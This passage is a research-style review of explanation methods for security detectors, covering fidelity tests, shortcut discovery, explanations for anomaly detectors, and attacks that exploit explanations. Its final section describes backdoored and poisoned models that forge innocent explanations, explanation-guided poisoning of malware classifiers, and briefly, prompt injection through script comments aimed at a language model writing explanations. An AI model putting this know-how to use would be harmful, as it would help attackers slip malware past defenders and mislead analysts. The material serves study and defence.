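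A method's ranking also depends on the test. On the Estonian alerts, integrated gradients came last for correlation but second for monotonicity, which measures whether the score keeps rising as researchers add features in order of importance. Plain gradients did almost as well as integrated gradients in the removal test on Drebin+ and Mimicus+, but had the lowest correlation in the table. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.668. A gradient measures how fast the score would change as a feature changes, so it may rank the features correctly but give the wrong sizes for their contributions.

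Even the same explanation method can rank features differently on the same kind of data. Warnecke and colleagues found that counts of JavaScript elements dominated the explanations of malicious PDF files. Bhusal and colleagues, using integrated gradients, found no JavaScript features among the top ten, and the positions of images in the file ranked first. Both teams used small neural networks and the same 135 features, but they may have encoded the features differently.

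The disagreements also affect single alerts. For one abnormal sequence of ten log events, plain gradients and DeepLIFT gave the most weight to the first event, a message that the machine was receiving a block of data. Several other methods counted that event as evidence against an anomaly. A security expert with more than ten years' experience thought the event should not have been a top choice.

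High fidelity did not guarantee usefulness either. Bhusal and colleagues tried to detect altered images by measuring how widely the attributions varied within each image. With plain gradients, a suitable threshold separated altered from normal images well. On one set of colour photographs, it caught 93.5% of the altered images, and 99.6% of the images it flagged were altered. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers set the threshold after looking at the distributions. Integrated gradients, which had the highest correlation, did not separate the two groups.

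A vendor therefore cannot choose an explanation method from a published ranking. It has to run the tests on its own detector.

### Finding shortcuts

Explanations have been most useful to the people who build detectors, because they can expose shortcuts. Warnecke and colleagues found suspicious features in all four systems. The PDF detector gave weight to how many US letter-sized boxes a document contained, and VulDeePecker gave weight to semicolons and brackets. Some important features made sense, such as an Android app's permission to send text messages, which malware uses to run up charges.

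Drichel and Meyer (2023), in *False Sense of Security*, studied detectors for domain names that malware generates. The malware computes a long list of names and tries them one by one until it reaches its operator's server. The operator needs to register only one of the names, but a defender would have to block them all. A neural network that used only the characters of a name separated these names from benign ones with 99.9% accuracy. It was trained on about 1.2 million names, and the benign ones came from failed lookups on a German university's network.

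The researchers computed explanations for these verdicts, used a program to group similar ones, and inspected the groups by hand. Many explanations highlighted dots, and some highlighted an initial "www.". This was because benign names in the training data had 7.1 dots on average, while malicious names had 1.1. To test directly whether the detectors relied on such features, the researchers put "www." in front of the 585,907 malicious names that the detectors had caught. The detectors then missed 74% of them. An attacker could add the prefix with almost no effort.

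The network also used the endings of names as a shortcut. When the researchers withheld all names from the Mirai malware during training, the network later caught every Mirai name ending in ".tech" but missed every one ending in ".support", though it had seen neither ending before. According to the explanations, the network was relying on the last two letters of ".tech". Switzerland's ending, ".ch", appeared on 2,063 malicious names in the training data but only 51 benign ones.

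The data had two other biases. Benign names were longer, and 7.6% of them were invalid, whereas every malicious name was valid. The researchers then trained a network only on the part of each name that an attacker has to register. Accuracy fell to 89%, and the network wrongly flagged 10.5% of benign names. The discarded parts carried information about the data, but an attacker can change them freely.

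In a more realistic test, a similarly restricted network was tried on 311 million benign names from a company's network, recorded about 17 months after the training data. It caught 86% of malicious names on average, but it also wrongly flagged 0.5% of the benign ones, which amounts to about 1.6 million false alarms.

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, looked for shortcuts with surrogate trees. Their program, Trustee, works as follows:

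1. It runs the detector on its training data and records the verdicts.
2. It trains a decision tree on a sample of the data, usually 30%, to predict those verdicts.
3. It finds cases where the tree and the detector disagree, adds them to the data with the detector's verdicts, and trains another tree. After about 50 rounds it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity.
4. It cuts this tree down to the few branches that cover the most inputs, for example ten.
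5. It repeats the whole process about ten times and keeps the tree that agrees most with the others.

A specialist then reads the tree and looks for rules that make no sense. The repetition in the last step is needed because sampling affects the result. In a test with 50 runs, a few trees agreed with the others on only about 80% of inputs.

One of the published models distinguished traffic that used a virtual private network (VPN) from traffic that did not. Trustee produced a decision tree that used only three bytes of each recording and matched all of the neural network's classifications. The bytes had nothing to do with VPNs. Most of the VPN recordings lacked a header that the other recordings had, which shifted all the later bytes. Byte 49 held a protocol number in the VPN recordings and part of a network card's address in the others.

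The researchers then changed the three bytes in the VPN recordings to resemble those in the other recordings. Under the tree's rules, this change should have made the neural network misclassify all the VPN traffic. But the network had other shortcuts available, and its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of target items found, stayed at 0.955. When the researchers altered the first 128 bytes, the score fell to 0.398. The tree had predicted every verdict on the original data, but it did not show everything the network could use.

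Another model detected Heartbleed attacks, which exploit a flaw in encryption software to read a server's memory. The tree identified all of them by the size of the largest packet in the server's reply. The researchers noticed that the attacks in the training data never closed the connection, so they generated 1,000 new attacks that did close it, with packets of similar size. The detector missed all 1,000. The tree had matched the detector on 99% of the original data, but its packet-size rule wrongly implied that the detector would catch these slightly different attacks.

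A third detector, nPrintML, received 4,480 features, one for each bit in the headers of the first few packets. The tree showed that it relied on the packets' "time to live", a counter whose starting value depends on the operating system. In the training data, the attacks came from machines outside the network and the benign traffic from machines inside it, so nPrintML could use the counter to tell them apart. On 12 hours of traffic from a California university, it detected 14% of the port scans and none of the 1,344 denial-of-service attempts, in which an attacker floods a server with requests.

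Jacobs and colleagues found signs of similar problems in all seven models they examined, although some were only potential. They warn that these models do not represent the whole field, because they could examine only models with public code and data. Finding no problems in a decision tree would not show that the detector it explains is sound.

A detector still relies on a shortcut after researchers find it. Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues (2023) propose in *In Search of netUnicorn* using each explanation to decide what new data to collect, then retraining the detector and explaining it again. They say this can improve a detector but cannot guarantee that it will work on other networks.

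Researchers can also look for shortcuts by searching the data directly. In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out that tools such as Trustee depend on the particular model and explanation method. Their own program, which they applied to 19 public datasets, ranks features by how much information each carries about the label, and an expert then decides whether the connection makes sense. A strong connection is only a possible sign of a shortcut, since good evidence of an attack also predicts the label. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) also starts from the data. It analyzed the VPN recordings that Trustee had examined and found that the shortcuts varied greatly between applications.

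### Inputs the detector never saw

Like LIME, fidelity tests remove features, which can create inputs unlike anything in the training data. If the score falls, the detector may have lost the evidence it relied on, or it may be responding to a strange input. Conversely, a detector that treats odd files as suspicious might keep flagging an altered file even if the explanation was right.

Giving every explanation method the same test may not make the comparison fair, because the rankings can depend on how features are removed. Drichel and Meyer compared 20 methods on domain names and removed characters in two ways. Deleting a character shortens the name, which matters because the network uses length. Replacing it with a padding symbol keeps the length but puts the symbol where the network has never seen it. Integrated gradients ranked first with deletion but seventh with padding, and deep Taylor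 decomposition fell from second to twelfth. Drichel and Meyer reported both sets of results, so readers can at least see which methods do well with only one kind of removal.

Researchers can also use more plausible replacements. For DAMD, Warnecke and colleagues replaced instructions with one that does nothing, although a long run of these would also look unusual. Wang and colleagues converted some absolute values in network traffic into relative ones, which hides information about a particular machine or session but keeps the structure of the data.

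Another option is to retrain the detector without the features, so that the altered inputs are no longer new to it. Jacobs and colleagues repeatedly retrained nPrintML, removing features until only one field of header options remained. The F1 score fell only from 0.999 to 0.990. This shows that the data contained many shortcuts, but not that the time-to-live explanation was wrong, because the retrained detector was a different model that could have learned to use other features.

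The most convincing reply is to test the detector on new inputs that could really occur, such as Heartbleed attacks that close the connection or domain names that start with "www.". If the detector fails on these, the failure can't be blamed on unrealistic input, because an attacker could send the same thing. Such tests take expert knowledge and each one checks a single suspicion, so they cannot easily replace automatic scoring of thousands of explanations.

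### Fidelity to the model and truth about the attack

If VulDeePecker relies on semicolons, the most faithful explanation will highlight them. A programmer might prefer a less faithful explanation that highlights a dangerous function call, but choosing explanations because they look sensible would hide the problem the developer needs to find.

Bhusal and colleagues showed a malware expert the features that different explanation methods had ranked highest for PDF files. The expert wanted to use only the explanations that ranked the positions of images first and discard the rest. That preference matched the expert's knowledge of malware, but the expert could not tell from the lists which features the detector had used.

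Kalakoti and colleagues measured fidelity and agreement with analysts separately. They calculated agreement as the share of an explanation's top features that were among five the SOC's analysts considered important. DeepLIFT had the highest fidelity and also the highest agreement, at 68%, compared with 53% for LIME, 47% for SHAP and 34% for integrated gradients. This is encouraging, but a detector that relied on shortcuts could easily produce the opposite result.

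An explanation can also agree with analysts without describing an attack. Of the five features, one is the number identifying the detection rule that fired, and three measure how common or typical the alert is. The fifth is the output of an older program that labels alerts as usual or unusual. An explanation that attributed the classifier's output mostly to this fifth feature could be faithful and match the analysts' list, but analysts would learn from it only that another program had also found the alert unusual.

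## Explaining alerts from detectors that learn only normal behaviour

Many detectors learn only from records of ordinary activity and flag whatever departs from it. These anomaly detectors can catch attacks that nobody has seen before, but their alerts are harder to explain than those of classifiers, which learn from both malicious and benign examples. If a classifier flags a laptop in the accounts department, a faithful explanation lists features that separated past attacks from benign activity. An anomaly detector has no past attacks to draw on. An explanation of its alert can report that the laptop doesn't normally contact a particular server at two in the morning, but this would be equally true if the company had just changed its payroll provider.

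An anomaly detector finds that something is unusual, but the analyst needs to know whether it is dangerous. Sommer and Paxson (2010) called this problem the semantic gap in *Outside the Closed World*. *DeepAID* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) argues that explanations of these detectors therefore have to show why the detector did not accept an input as normal, rather than why it classed the input as an attack, as they would for a classifier.

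### How reconstruction errors can blame the wrong feature

A common anomaly detector is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from those numbers. It learns patterns from normal records, so it rebuilds similar records accurately and records that break those patterns poorly. The detector measures the difference between the input and the rebuilt version, often as the average squared difference, and raises an alert if this difference exceeds a threshold.

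The easiest way to explain an alert is to list the features with the largest reconstruction errors. Nadeem and colleagues include reconstruction loss among the forms of explanation that security researchers use. The list takes almost no computation, but it can be misleading.

Suppose an autoencoder monitors the number of requests a machine sends and the number of replies it receives. The two are always equal in the training data, so the network can compress them into a single number and rebuild (4, 4) perfectly. Then a fault or an attack cuts the requests to 0 while the replies stay at 4. The network reconstructs (0, 4) as (2, 2), the closest pair of equal numbers. Both features have a squared error of 4, so an explanation based on these errors gives them equal weight, although only the requests changed.

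The result can be worse if the features have different scales. Suppose each request normally brings three reply packets, and an idle machine receives three unrequested packets. The network rebuilds (0, 3) as (0.9, 2.7). The squared error is 0.81 for the requests and 0.09 for the packets, so the request count gets 90% of the blame even though it did not change. Dividing all the packet counts by three would split the blame evenly again. The explanation therefore depends partly on the units the developer chose.

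More features can help show which one changed. If a third feature always equals the first two in normal data, the network rebuilds (0, 4, 4) as about (2.7, 2.7, 2.7), and the changed feature gets two-thirds of the error. But no method can tell from (0, 4) alone whether the requests fell from 4 or the replies rose from 0. To tell which happened, an analyst needs to know what the machine was doing earlier.

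### Comparing an anomaly with something normal

DeepAID explains an anomaly with a counterfactual, called a reference, that the detector accepts as normal. For an autoencoder, the search minimises

‖x* − x‖₂ + λ‖x* − x‖₀, provided that the reconstruction error of x* is below the alert threshold

Here x is the anomaly and x* the reference. The first term is the distance between them, the second counts how many features differ, and λ sets how much that count matters. Without the second term, the best reference for (0, 4) would be (2, 2), which changes both features and brings back the original problem. With it, (2, 2) costs 2.83 + 2λ, whereas (4, 4) costs 4 + λ. If λ is above about 1.17, DeepAID would prefer to change one feature. It would still have no reason to choose (4, 4) over (0, 0), which costs the same. (This calculation ignores the small error that the threshold allows.)

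Counting changed features makes the exact problem very hard to solve. DeepAID therefore adjusts the reference in up to 20 rounds. In each round, it resets every feature except the most influential one to its original value.

Some anomaly detectors predict the next event in a sequence and raise an alert if the actual event was improbable. For these detectors, DeepAID first determines whether to attribute the alert to the last event or to earlier ones. It selects the last event if changing the earlier ones would barely make it more probable and the detector gave a different event a high probability. In one sequence from a computing cluster's logs, DeepAID replaced "failed to transfer block" with a routine message. In another, it replaced the first event with "receiving block", probably because the system had updated its record of stored data without any earlier sign of receiving data. Han and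 colleagues say an expert would have to analyse the second case because no well-known rule covers it.

The researchers tested DeepAID on Kitsune, which uses a group of autoencoders and more than 100 statistics to monitor network traffic, and on the log detector DeepLog. They replaced the features that each method named and measured how often the anomaly then passed as normal. On Kitsune, with a tenth of the features replaced, DeepAID's rate was more than 50% above the other methods'. This test favours DeepAID because it searches for the changes that make the detector accept a record. The researchers also had to apply LIME, LEMNA and DeepLIFT to a stand-in classifier trained on artificial anomalies, because these methods don't directly support detectors that learn only normal data.

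A reference is normal only in the sense that the detector accepts it. In one example, an infected machine was scanning its local network, and the explanation compared about 100,000 packets in five seconds with about 10,000 in the reference. An analyst might not consider 10,000 packets ordinary either. The explanation also showed that the packets were nearly all the same length, which fits a scan. But the example assumes the operator already knows the traffic is a scan and wants to check whether the detector has learned something sensible. A tier-1 analyst would not yet know what the traffic is.

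DeepAID was more clearly useful for debugging. Some of Kitsune's false alarms had feature values around 10²⁸, where the reference had 1 or 10. The researchers traced these values to an approximation in Kitsune's code. When they replaced it with an exact calculation, false alarms fell from 1,556 to 79, while Kitsune still detected 66,476 attack records, down from 66,597.

*CADE* compares an anomaly with the nearest group that the model has learned. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021) designed it for samples that drift away from a classifier's training data, such as malware from a new family. CADE needs labelled groups for training, so it is not a normal-only detector, but a drifting sample presents a similar difficulty because the model has learned no class for it.

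CADE trains an autoencoder to place samples from the same group close together and samples from different groups far apart. It flags a sample that lies unusually far from the centre of every group, allowing for how spread out each group is. To explain the flag, CADE takes a typical member of the nearest group and looks for a small set of features that, when copied from that member into the sample, brings the sample closest to the group's centre. It doesn't require the sample to become a member of the group, because a few changes often can't move it that far.

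Yang and colleagues tested the explanations on Android malware, with 1,340 features per app, and on network connections with 83. In each case they withheld one kind of attack from training. They compared CADE with randomly chosen features, a method that tries to push the sample across the detector's boundary, and COIN, which fits simple classifiers between an outlier and its neighbours:

| Features chosen by | Android: distance to nearest group | Android: no longer flagged | Network: distance to nearest group | Network: no longer flagged |
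|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.36 | – | 11.72 | – |
| Random choice | 5.42 | 0% | 11.55 | 0% |
| Boundary method | 3.96 | 0% | 6.18 | 0.4% |
| COIN | 6.22 | 0% | 8.92 | 0% |
| CADE | 0.07 | 97.6% | 2.35 | 1.4% |

The distance columns measure what CADE is designed to minimise, so its lead there is expected. The Android result is more impressive, because nearly all the altered apps also stopped triggering the detector. On the network data, the features CADE identified do make connections stranger, since changing them removed 80% of the distance, but the detector still flagged almost all the altered connections.

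CADE chose about 45 features per Android app on average, which is a lot for an analyst to read during a shift. For one app from the withheld FakeDoc family, the researchers compared the chosen features with published malware reports. Many concerned text messages, which FakeDoc uses to sign victims up for paid services. This was a reasonable check, but the researchers did it themselves and knew the family. They also tested CADE on 20,613 Windows malware samples from a security company. For one banking trojan, the chosen features included the tool used to compress the file, which distinguished it from the nearest known family. Legitimate software is often compressed too, so this difference alone would not show an analyst that the file was dangerous.

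### Rules and analysts' labels

A set of rules could describe everything a detector classifies as normal, so that an analyst could see which rule the flagged activity broke. Han and colleagues mention work by Barbado and Corcho (2019) on extracting rules from a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data. Han and colleagues left rule extraction out of their comparison because it explains the whole model, whereas DeepAID explains single alerts.

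The number of rules needed depends on which conditions they may contain. If the autoencoder in the earlier example tolerates a difference of 1, the single rule "raise an alert when requests and replies differ by more than 1" describes it. But many rule methods, including ordinary decision trees, test one feature at a time, so they would need rules such as "requests are 3 or 4 and replies are 3 or 4". For counts from 0 to 100, covering all the normal pairs would take 100 of these rules. Even a perfect list would describe only what is normal, so an event that matched none of the rules would not necessarily be malicious.

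DeepAID's extension, Distiller, gets the missing judgement from analysts. An analyst reads an explanation and attaches a label, such as "port scan" or "false alarm". Distiller divides each feature's range into 20 intervals and stores the intervals that appeared in the explanation, in order of importance. When a later alert has a similar explanation, Distiller suggests the same label.

The researchers tested Distiller with labels from two public datasets instead of human feedback, which they considered too subjective for a fair comparison. They gave it 200 examples of each of five attack types. On new traffic, its F1 score was 0.978 when explanations had 15 features, compared with 0.688 for a random forest trained on the same examples. With ten attack types, Distiller's score fell to 0.900. In another test, they marked ten false alarms as normal, and the false-positive rate fell from about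 8% to between 0% and 2.2%, depending on the settings.

These results suggest that the explanations contain enough information to distinguish attack types. They don't show that an analyst could do so by reading the explanations, because the labels came from people who already knew what each attack was. If an analyst mistakes an attack for routine maintenance, Distiller will repeat the mistake on similar alerts. Han and colleagues acknowledge that DeepAID's value may depend on the operator's expertise and leave that question to future work.

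### Events around the alert

An isolated event can be ambiguous even with a good explanation. *DEEPCASE* (van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a link to a newly registered website, a download with a self-signed certificate, a compressed program and regular contact with an outside server. Each could be harmless on its own, as when the website belongs to a start-up or the regular contact is a program checking for updates, but together they look like an infection.

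For each security event, DeepCASE examines up to ten earlier events on the same device within a day. It can take alerts from an anomaly detector but isn't one itself. Its neural network predicts the current event from the earlier ones and gives each of them an attention weight, with the weights adding up to 1. If the prediction fails, DeepCASE searches for the weights that would have made the actual event most likely. It then groups sequences with similar weights so that an analyst can review a few from each group and apply the verdict to the rest of that group.

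The main dataset in the DeepCASE evaluation contained 10.5 million events from 20 organisations over five months. Security operators had already confirmed that about 45,000 of these events were parts of attacks, and the evaluation used the existing labels to simulate an operator's review. In the first month, DeepCASE sorted 94% of two million sequences into 1,642 groups. Within each of 1,404 groups, all sequences had the same risk level, so an operator would have needed to review only a few per group. The other 238 groups contained sequences with different risk levels. Over the following months, DeepCASE handled 87% of events automatically and reduced the number that needed inspection by 91%. It underestimated the risk of fewer than 0.01% of the events it covered.

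Those figures, which use labels from real work, measure how well old verdicts carry over to similar sequences, but not whether the attention weights help an analyst reach a first verdict. The weights show which earlier events helped to predict the alert, but an event can predict an alert without causing it. DeepCASE also helps least with unfamiliar activity. In the first month it couldn't group about 111,000 sequences, and in 96% of these cases the network was not confident enough, even after the search for better weights. DeepCASE passes such sequences to an analyst, who has to investigate them with other tools.

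An explanation can include more of the surrounding activity when software on the machine records processes and files. *PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) explains alerts from KAIROS, a detector that represents a computer's activity as a graph. The points are processes, files and network connections, and each event links two of them. KAIROS learns from normal activity to predict the type of event, such as a read or a write, that will link two points. It treats events that it predicts badly as unusual, and enough unusual events in related 15-minute periods trigger an alert.

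PROVEX selects up to 25 of the most unusual events in each period and runs three existing kinds of explanation method on them. Each method learns which links it can remove from KAIROS's input without changing the result much. One version learns a range of plausible explanations instead of a single one, because a graph can contain several equally good ones. PROVEX does not yet show this uncertainty to the analyst.

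The test covered one attack on one computer, in a public dataset from a US defence research programme. A web server started a command shell, which wrote to a file and contacted an outside address. Dhanuka and Rastogi removed individual links and ran KAIROS again:

| Link removed | Importance according to PROVEX | Change in anomaly score | Still an alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server starts shell | 0.85 | −78% | No |
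| Shell writes to a temporary file | 0.79 | −52% | No |
| Shell contacts outside address | 0.72 | −41% | No |
| Login service writes to log | 0.12 | −3% | Yes |
| Scheduler writes to a temporary file | 0.08 | −1% | Yes |

The ranking matches the effect on the detector, but the first three reductions add up to 171%, so they overlap and are not separate shares of the alert. The paper reports that removing the highlighted links lowered the model's probability by 0.82 on average, while keeping only those links lowered it by 0.15. The second measure, called sufficiency, is hard to interpret because the paper elsewhere defines it so that a high value is good. Dhanuka and Rastogi did not measure stability.

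PROVEX is meant to enhance analysts' trust, according to its subtitle, but the evidence that people would find it useful comes from the researchers' own analysis and informal feedback from peers. They ran no formal study with analysts and have not yet built the planned dashboard. They also report false alarms from the period after the attack, when KAIROS flagged rare but harmless activity such as system maintenance. PROVEX correctly identified the events that KAIROS had flagged as unusual. An analyst could take this as support for the alert, or could recognise the maintenance and close the alert, and without a study nobody knows which is more likely.

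### What a useful test would need

To test whether explaining an anomaly helps analysts judge alerts, a researcher would need analysts who don't already know the correct verdicts. The alerts would have to include harmless oddities as well as attacks, because an explanation that makes every alert look convincing would score well if all the alerts were attacks. The correct verdicts would also have to be established independently of the detector and the explanation.

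The comparison group should see the same alerts and the machine's recent history, but no explanation. Otherwise, an improvement might come only from showing analysts more data. A third group could receive explanations that name randomly chosen features. If this group became as confident as the group given real explanations, or escalated as many alerts, explanations would be persuading analysts regardless of their content.

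If analysts judge 70% of alerts correctly without an explanation, such a study would need about 290 judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 80% at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if each analyst judged many alerts, because one person's judgements tend to be similar.

The researcher should also report missed attacks and false escalations separately. Suppose an explanation raises the share of attacks that analysts escalate from 80% to 90%, but raises the share of harmless alerts they escalate from 10% to 20%. In a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless alerts, accuracy would stay at 85%, so the explanation would seem to have no effect. In the earlier example of 99 real alerts and 1,000 false ones, the SOC would catch about ten more attacks but carry out 100 more needless investigations.

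## Experiments in which attackers exploit explanations

An attacker who knows that a security team reads explanations can prepare a file that produces a misleading explanation, tamper with the detector, or study explanations to learn what to change. Researchers have done all three in experiments, though often on photographs or with more access than a criminal would usually have.

### What the attacker controls and wants

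*Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) sorts about 30 studies by whether the attacker can change the input, the model, or the whole system that produces verdicts and explanations. Attackers also differ in what they know. White-box attackers have the detector's internal parameters, while black-box attackers can only submit inputs and read the outputs.

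An attacker could try to make the detector clear the malicious document while the explanation still lists the macro and the shell call. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) points out that this makes little sense for malware, because a "benign" verdict next to a list of malicious features would look odd. The attacker would do better to change both, so that the detector clears the document and the explanation lists harmless features such as its fonts. Or the attacker could leave the alert in place and change only the explanation, hoping that an analyst will see the fonts and close the alert as a false alarm.

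Changing only the explanation is probably the attack goal that matters most for triage. If the detector clears a document, there is usually no alert, so nobody reads an explanation. Forging the explanation for a cleared document helps the attacker only if someone reviews cleared documents or a program checks explanations for signs of attack.

A dishonest vendor can manipulate explanations most easily because it controls the whole system. It can issue verdicts from a detector that relies on shortcuts, but generate the explanations from a more credible model. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a survey, reports that users would need an impractically large number of queries to detect such manipulation.

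### Altered inputs with innocent explanations

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, altered photographs so that a classifier gave a wrong answer but the explanation still resembled that of the original photograph. Their program searched for small changes to the pixels that minimised

(error in reaching the chosen verdict) + λ × (difference from the chosen explanation)

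where λ sets how much the explanation counts. The attacker had white-box access to both the classifier and the explanation method.

The researchers tried this on two classifiers and four explanation methods, with 1,000 photographs per classifier. The classifiers gave the attacker's chosen answer in 96% to 100% of cases. The researchers measured how closely the new explanations matched the old ones by dividing the area that both highlighted by the area that either highlighted. For a method that adds noise to parts of the image to see which ones matter, this overlap was 0.65, compared with 0.21 when the attack ignored explanations. For a method in which a second neural network predicts the explanation, it was 0.93, compared with 0.29. The attack also worked on a skin-disease classifier, where the overlap exceeded 0.62 for all four methods.

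The attacker could even pick an arbitrary explanation, such as a randomly placed circle. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is possible because each method describes only one aspect of the network's behaviour, so an attacker can make the method produce the chosen explanation and still change the verdict.

Integrated gradients make this harder, but not impossible. The contributions must add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's, so lowering a score from 0.9 to 0.1 must change them by at least 0.8 in total. An analyst would almost certainly notice that in a document with two features. But a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so the average change could be as small as 0.000016 per pixel. Detectors with thousands of features also let an attacker spread the change over many small contributions.

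Many security features can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, so the photograph experiments don't show that a malware author could fool an explanation method with a program that still works.

Explanations written by a language model are open to a simpler attack called prompt injection. The model reads text from the log or file, some of which the attacker may have written. A comment in a malicious script could describe the script as routine maintenance or give the model instructions. The attack requires no calculation or access to the model's parameters.

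### Backdoors that hide from explanations

A model with a backdoor behaves normally unless an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Explanations can expose an ordinary backdoor because they tend to highlight the trigger. Noppel and colleagues trained models in which the trigger changes the explanation as well as the verdict. They assumed the attacker controls training.

Researchers took a classifier of small photographs that was 91.9% accurate and retrained it to respond to a trigger of 4 by 4 pixels, covering 1.6% of the image. In one set of tests, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen verdict at least 99.6% of the time. The explanation then showed a square, a fixed random pattern or roughly the opposite of the original explanation. An analyst who sees a random pattern might blame the explanation method and exclude the image from the analysis. Without the trigger,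 accuracy stayed between 91% and 92%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the tampering.

The researchers also built a version of the backdoor that kept the original explanation, and tested it against two programs that use explanations to stop backdoors. SentiNet cuts out the area that an explanation highlights and checks whether pasting it into other images changes how the model classifies them. The highlighted area overlapped with the trigger by 71% for an ordinary backdoor, but by less than 1% for the disguised one. A classifier trained on SentiNet's measurements identified images containing an ordinary trigger almost perfectly, but was right at most 65% of the time for the disguised backdoor, compared with 50% for guessing. Februus, the other program, paints over the highlighted area. This cut the ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 6%, but the disguised backdoor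 still succeeded more than 99% of the time.

The researchers also put a backdoor into an Android malware detector. When malware carried the trigger, the detector classified it as benign and the explanation highlighted benign features, regardless of which malicious features the app contained. This experiment is closer to a SOC's work than the one with photographs, but the attacker still has to control the training or replace the finished model. A SOC that downloads a ready-made model is therefore more exposed than one that trains its own.

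More recently, Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, relaxes this requirement by combining two weaker attacks. The attacker poisons the training data to change the verdict and slightly alters each input to forge the explanation. The attacker could then let the victim train the model.

### Explanations as a guide for attackers

Antivirus vendors often train their detectors on shared collections of files. Anyone can submit a file, and existing antivirus engines label it. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who submits harmless programs containing a hidden pattern. The engines correctly label them benign, and a detector trained on them learns to treat the pattern as a sign that a file is harmless. The attacker then adds the pattern to malware. SHAP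 values help the attacker choose the pattern by showing which features carry the most weight and which feature values count towards a benign verdict.

The researchers considered this more realistic than an attacker who controls the training, since security companies usually guard that control. Their main detector combined decision trees and learned from 600,000 Windows programs with 2,351 features each. An attacker with full access could set eight features to any value found in benign programs, and needed to mark only 6,000 programs, or 1% of the training data. The detector had caught all of the marked malware before the attack, but then caught less than 3% of it. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average.

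But most of these features are difficult to change in a working program. Many are scrambled summaries of the program's contents, and others depend on each other. For example, adding a writable section also increases the total number of sections. The researchers therefore built a tool that could change 17 features in real Windows programs. With this limit and the same share of marked files, the detector caught 45% to 59% of the marked malware, whether the attacker had full access, could only query the detector or chose the pattern with a different detector. A less conspicuous pattern, made of values that often occur together in benign programs, was less effective, and the detector still caught 83% of the malware that carried it.

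The researchers ran a sample of the marked programs in an isolated environment to check whether they still worked. All the marked benign programs still appeared benign, but only 61% to 66% of the marked malware was still malicious. After also excluding programs that the tool could not mark, they estimated that an attacker could use about 47% of existing malware. They found similar weaknesses in detectors for other file types. A PDF detector caught 21% of marked malware when 1.5% of the training data was marked, and an Android detector caught 43% when 2% was marked.

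This is much stronger evidence of a practical threat than the photograph experiments, although the attacker had to know which features the detector used. The contribution of the explanations is less clear. All three attack strategies that the researchers compared used SHAP to choose features, so the comparison cannot show how well an attacker would have done without it.

Explanations can also help an attacker copy a detector. If a detector computes its score as b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₃₅x₁₃₅, an attacker who sees only scores needs 136 suitable inputs to work out b and the 135 weights. If each score comes with its gradients, one input is enough, because the gradients are the weights. Real detectors are rarely this simple, and one explanation describes a neural network only near one input, but the explanation still reveals more than a score does.

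Explanations may also leak training data. Nadeem and colleagues list offensive uses of explanations that include reconstructing training data and determining whether it contained a particular record. Bhusal and colleagues warn that an attacker could recover significant parts of a dataset. An explanation that shows similar past cases reveals records without any attack. If a vendor trains one detector on several customers' alerts, such an explanation could show one customer's file names to another.

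A counterfactual helps an attacker most directly, since it states a change that would clear the item. The attacker can't always use that change, because deleting the shell call, for instance, would clear the malicious document but might also disable it. Shortcuts are more useful to an attacker, who can exploit them without affecting the malicious behaviour. For example, Drichel and Meyer got the idea of adding "www." to malicious domain names from explanations, and an attacker could have done the same.

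### Defences and their costs

A vendor can try to filter marked files out of its training data. Severi and colleagues tested three filters on the decision-tree detector, each time with 6,000 marked files among 300,000 benign ones:

| Pattern | Filter | Marked files removed | Benign files removed | Marked malware caught, before and after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | Search for outliers | 6,000 | 11,480 | 56% → 99% |
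| Conspicuous | Search for dense clusters | 3,372 | 93,430 | 56% → 71% |
| Conspicuous | Spectral analysis | 961 | 44,999 | 56% → 67% |
| Blended | Search for outliers | 204 | 8,927 | 83% → 84% |
| Blended | Search for dense clusters | 1,607 | 115,282 | 83% → 84% |
| Blended | Spectral analysis | 328 | 45,000 | 83% → 79% |

The search for outliers stopped the stronger attack with moderate side effects, but none of the filters worked well against the blended pattern. The test conditions also favored the filters by limiting them to the 32 most important features, on the assumption that an attacker would choose from those. When the search for outliers used all the features, it found about 1% of the marked files. Discarding a third of the benign files could also cause more false alarms, since a detector needs many examples of unusual but legitimate software.

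Comparing several explanation methods can expose forged explanations. Zhang and colleagues found that a photograph altered to fool one method rarely produced a convincing explanation from another. But methods often disagree about unaltered inputs too, so disagreement alone is weak evidence of an attack. An attacker can also target several methods at once. In the disguised-backdoor experiments, a single model produced forged explanations under three methods, though targeting more methods takes more computation and the attacker may not know which ones the defender uses.

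Averaging explanations over 50 slightly noisy copies of an input weakened one of the disguised backdoors a little, but required many times more computation. When the researchers retrained the model with this defence in mind, the backdoor worked as well as before. Zhang and colleagues had a similar result with a program that detects altered photographs by smoothing them. It caught about 99% of the altered photographs for both explanation methods tested, but only 17% for one and 3% for the other once the attack took the program into account. A defence tested only against attackers who don't know about it may therefore offer little protection.

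Another defence is to train on forged examples, as Zhang and colleagues did with the network that predicts explanations. Altered photographs then produced visibly different explanations, while explanations for ordinary photographs hardly changed. Only explanation methods that are themselves trained models can use this defence directly. Noppel proposes a version that trains the classifier to resist forged explanations. Such training can require a lot of computation because the program has to calculate how explanations change as well as how scores change.

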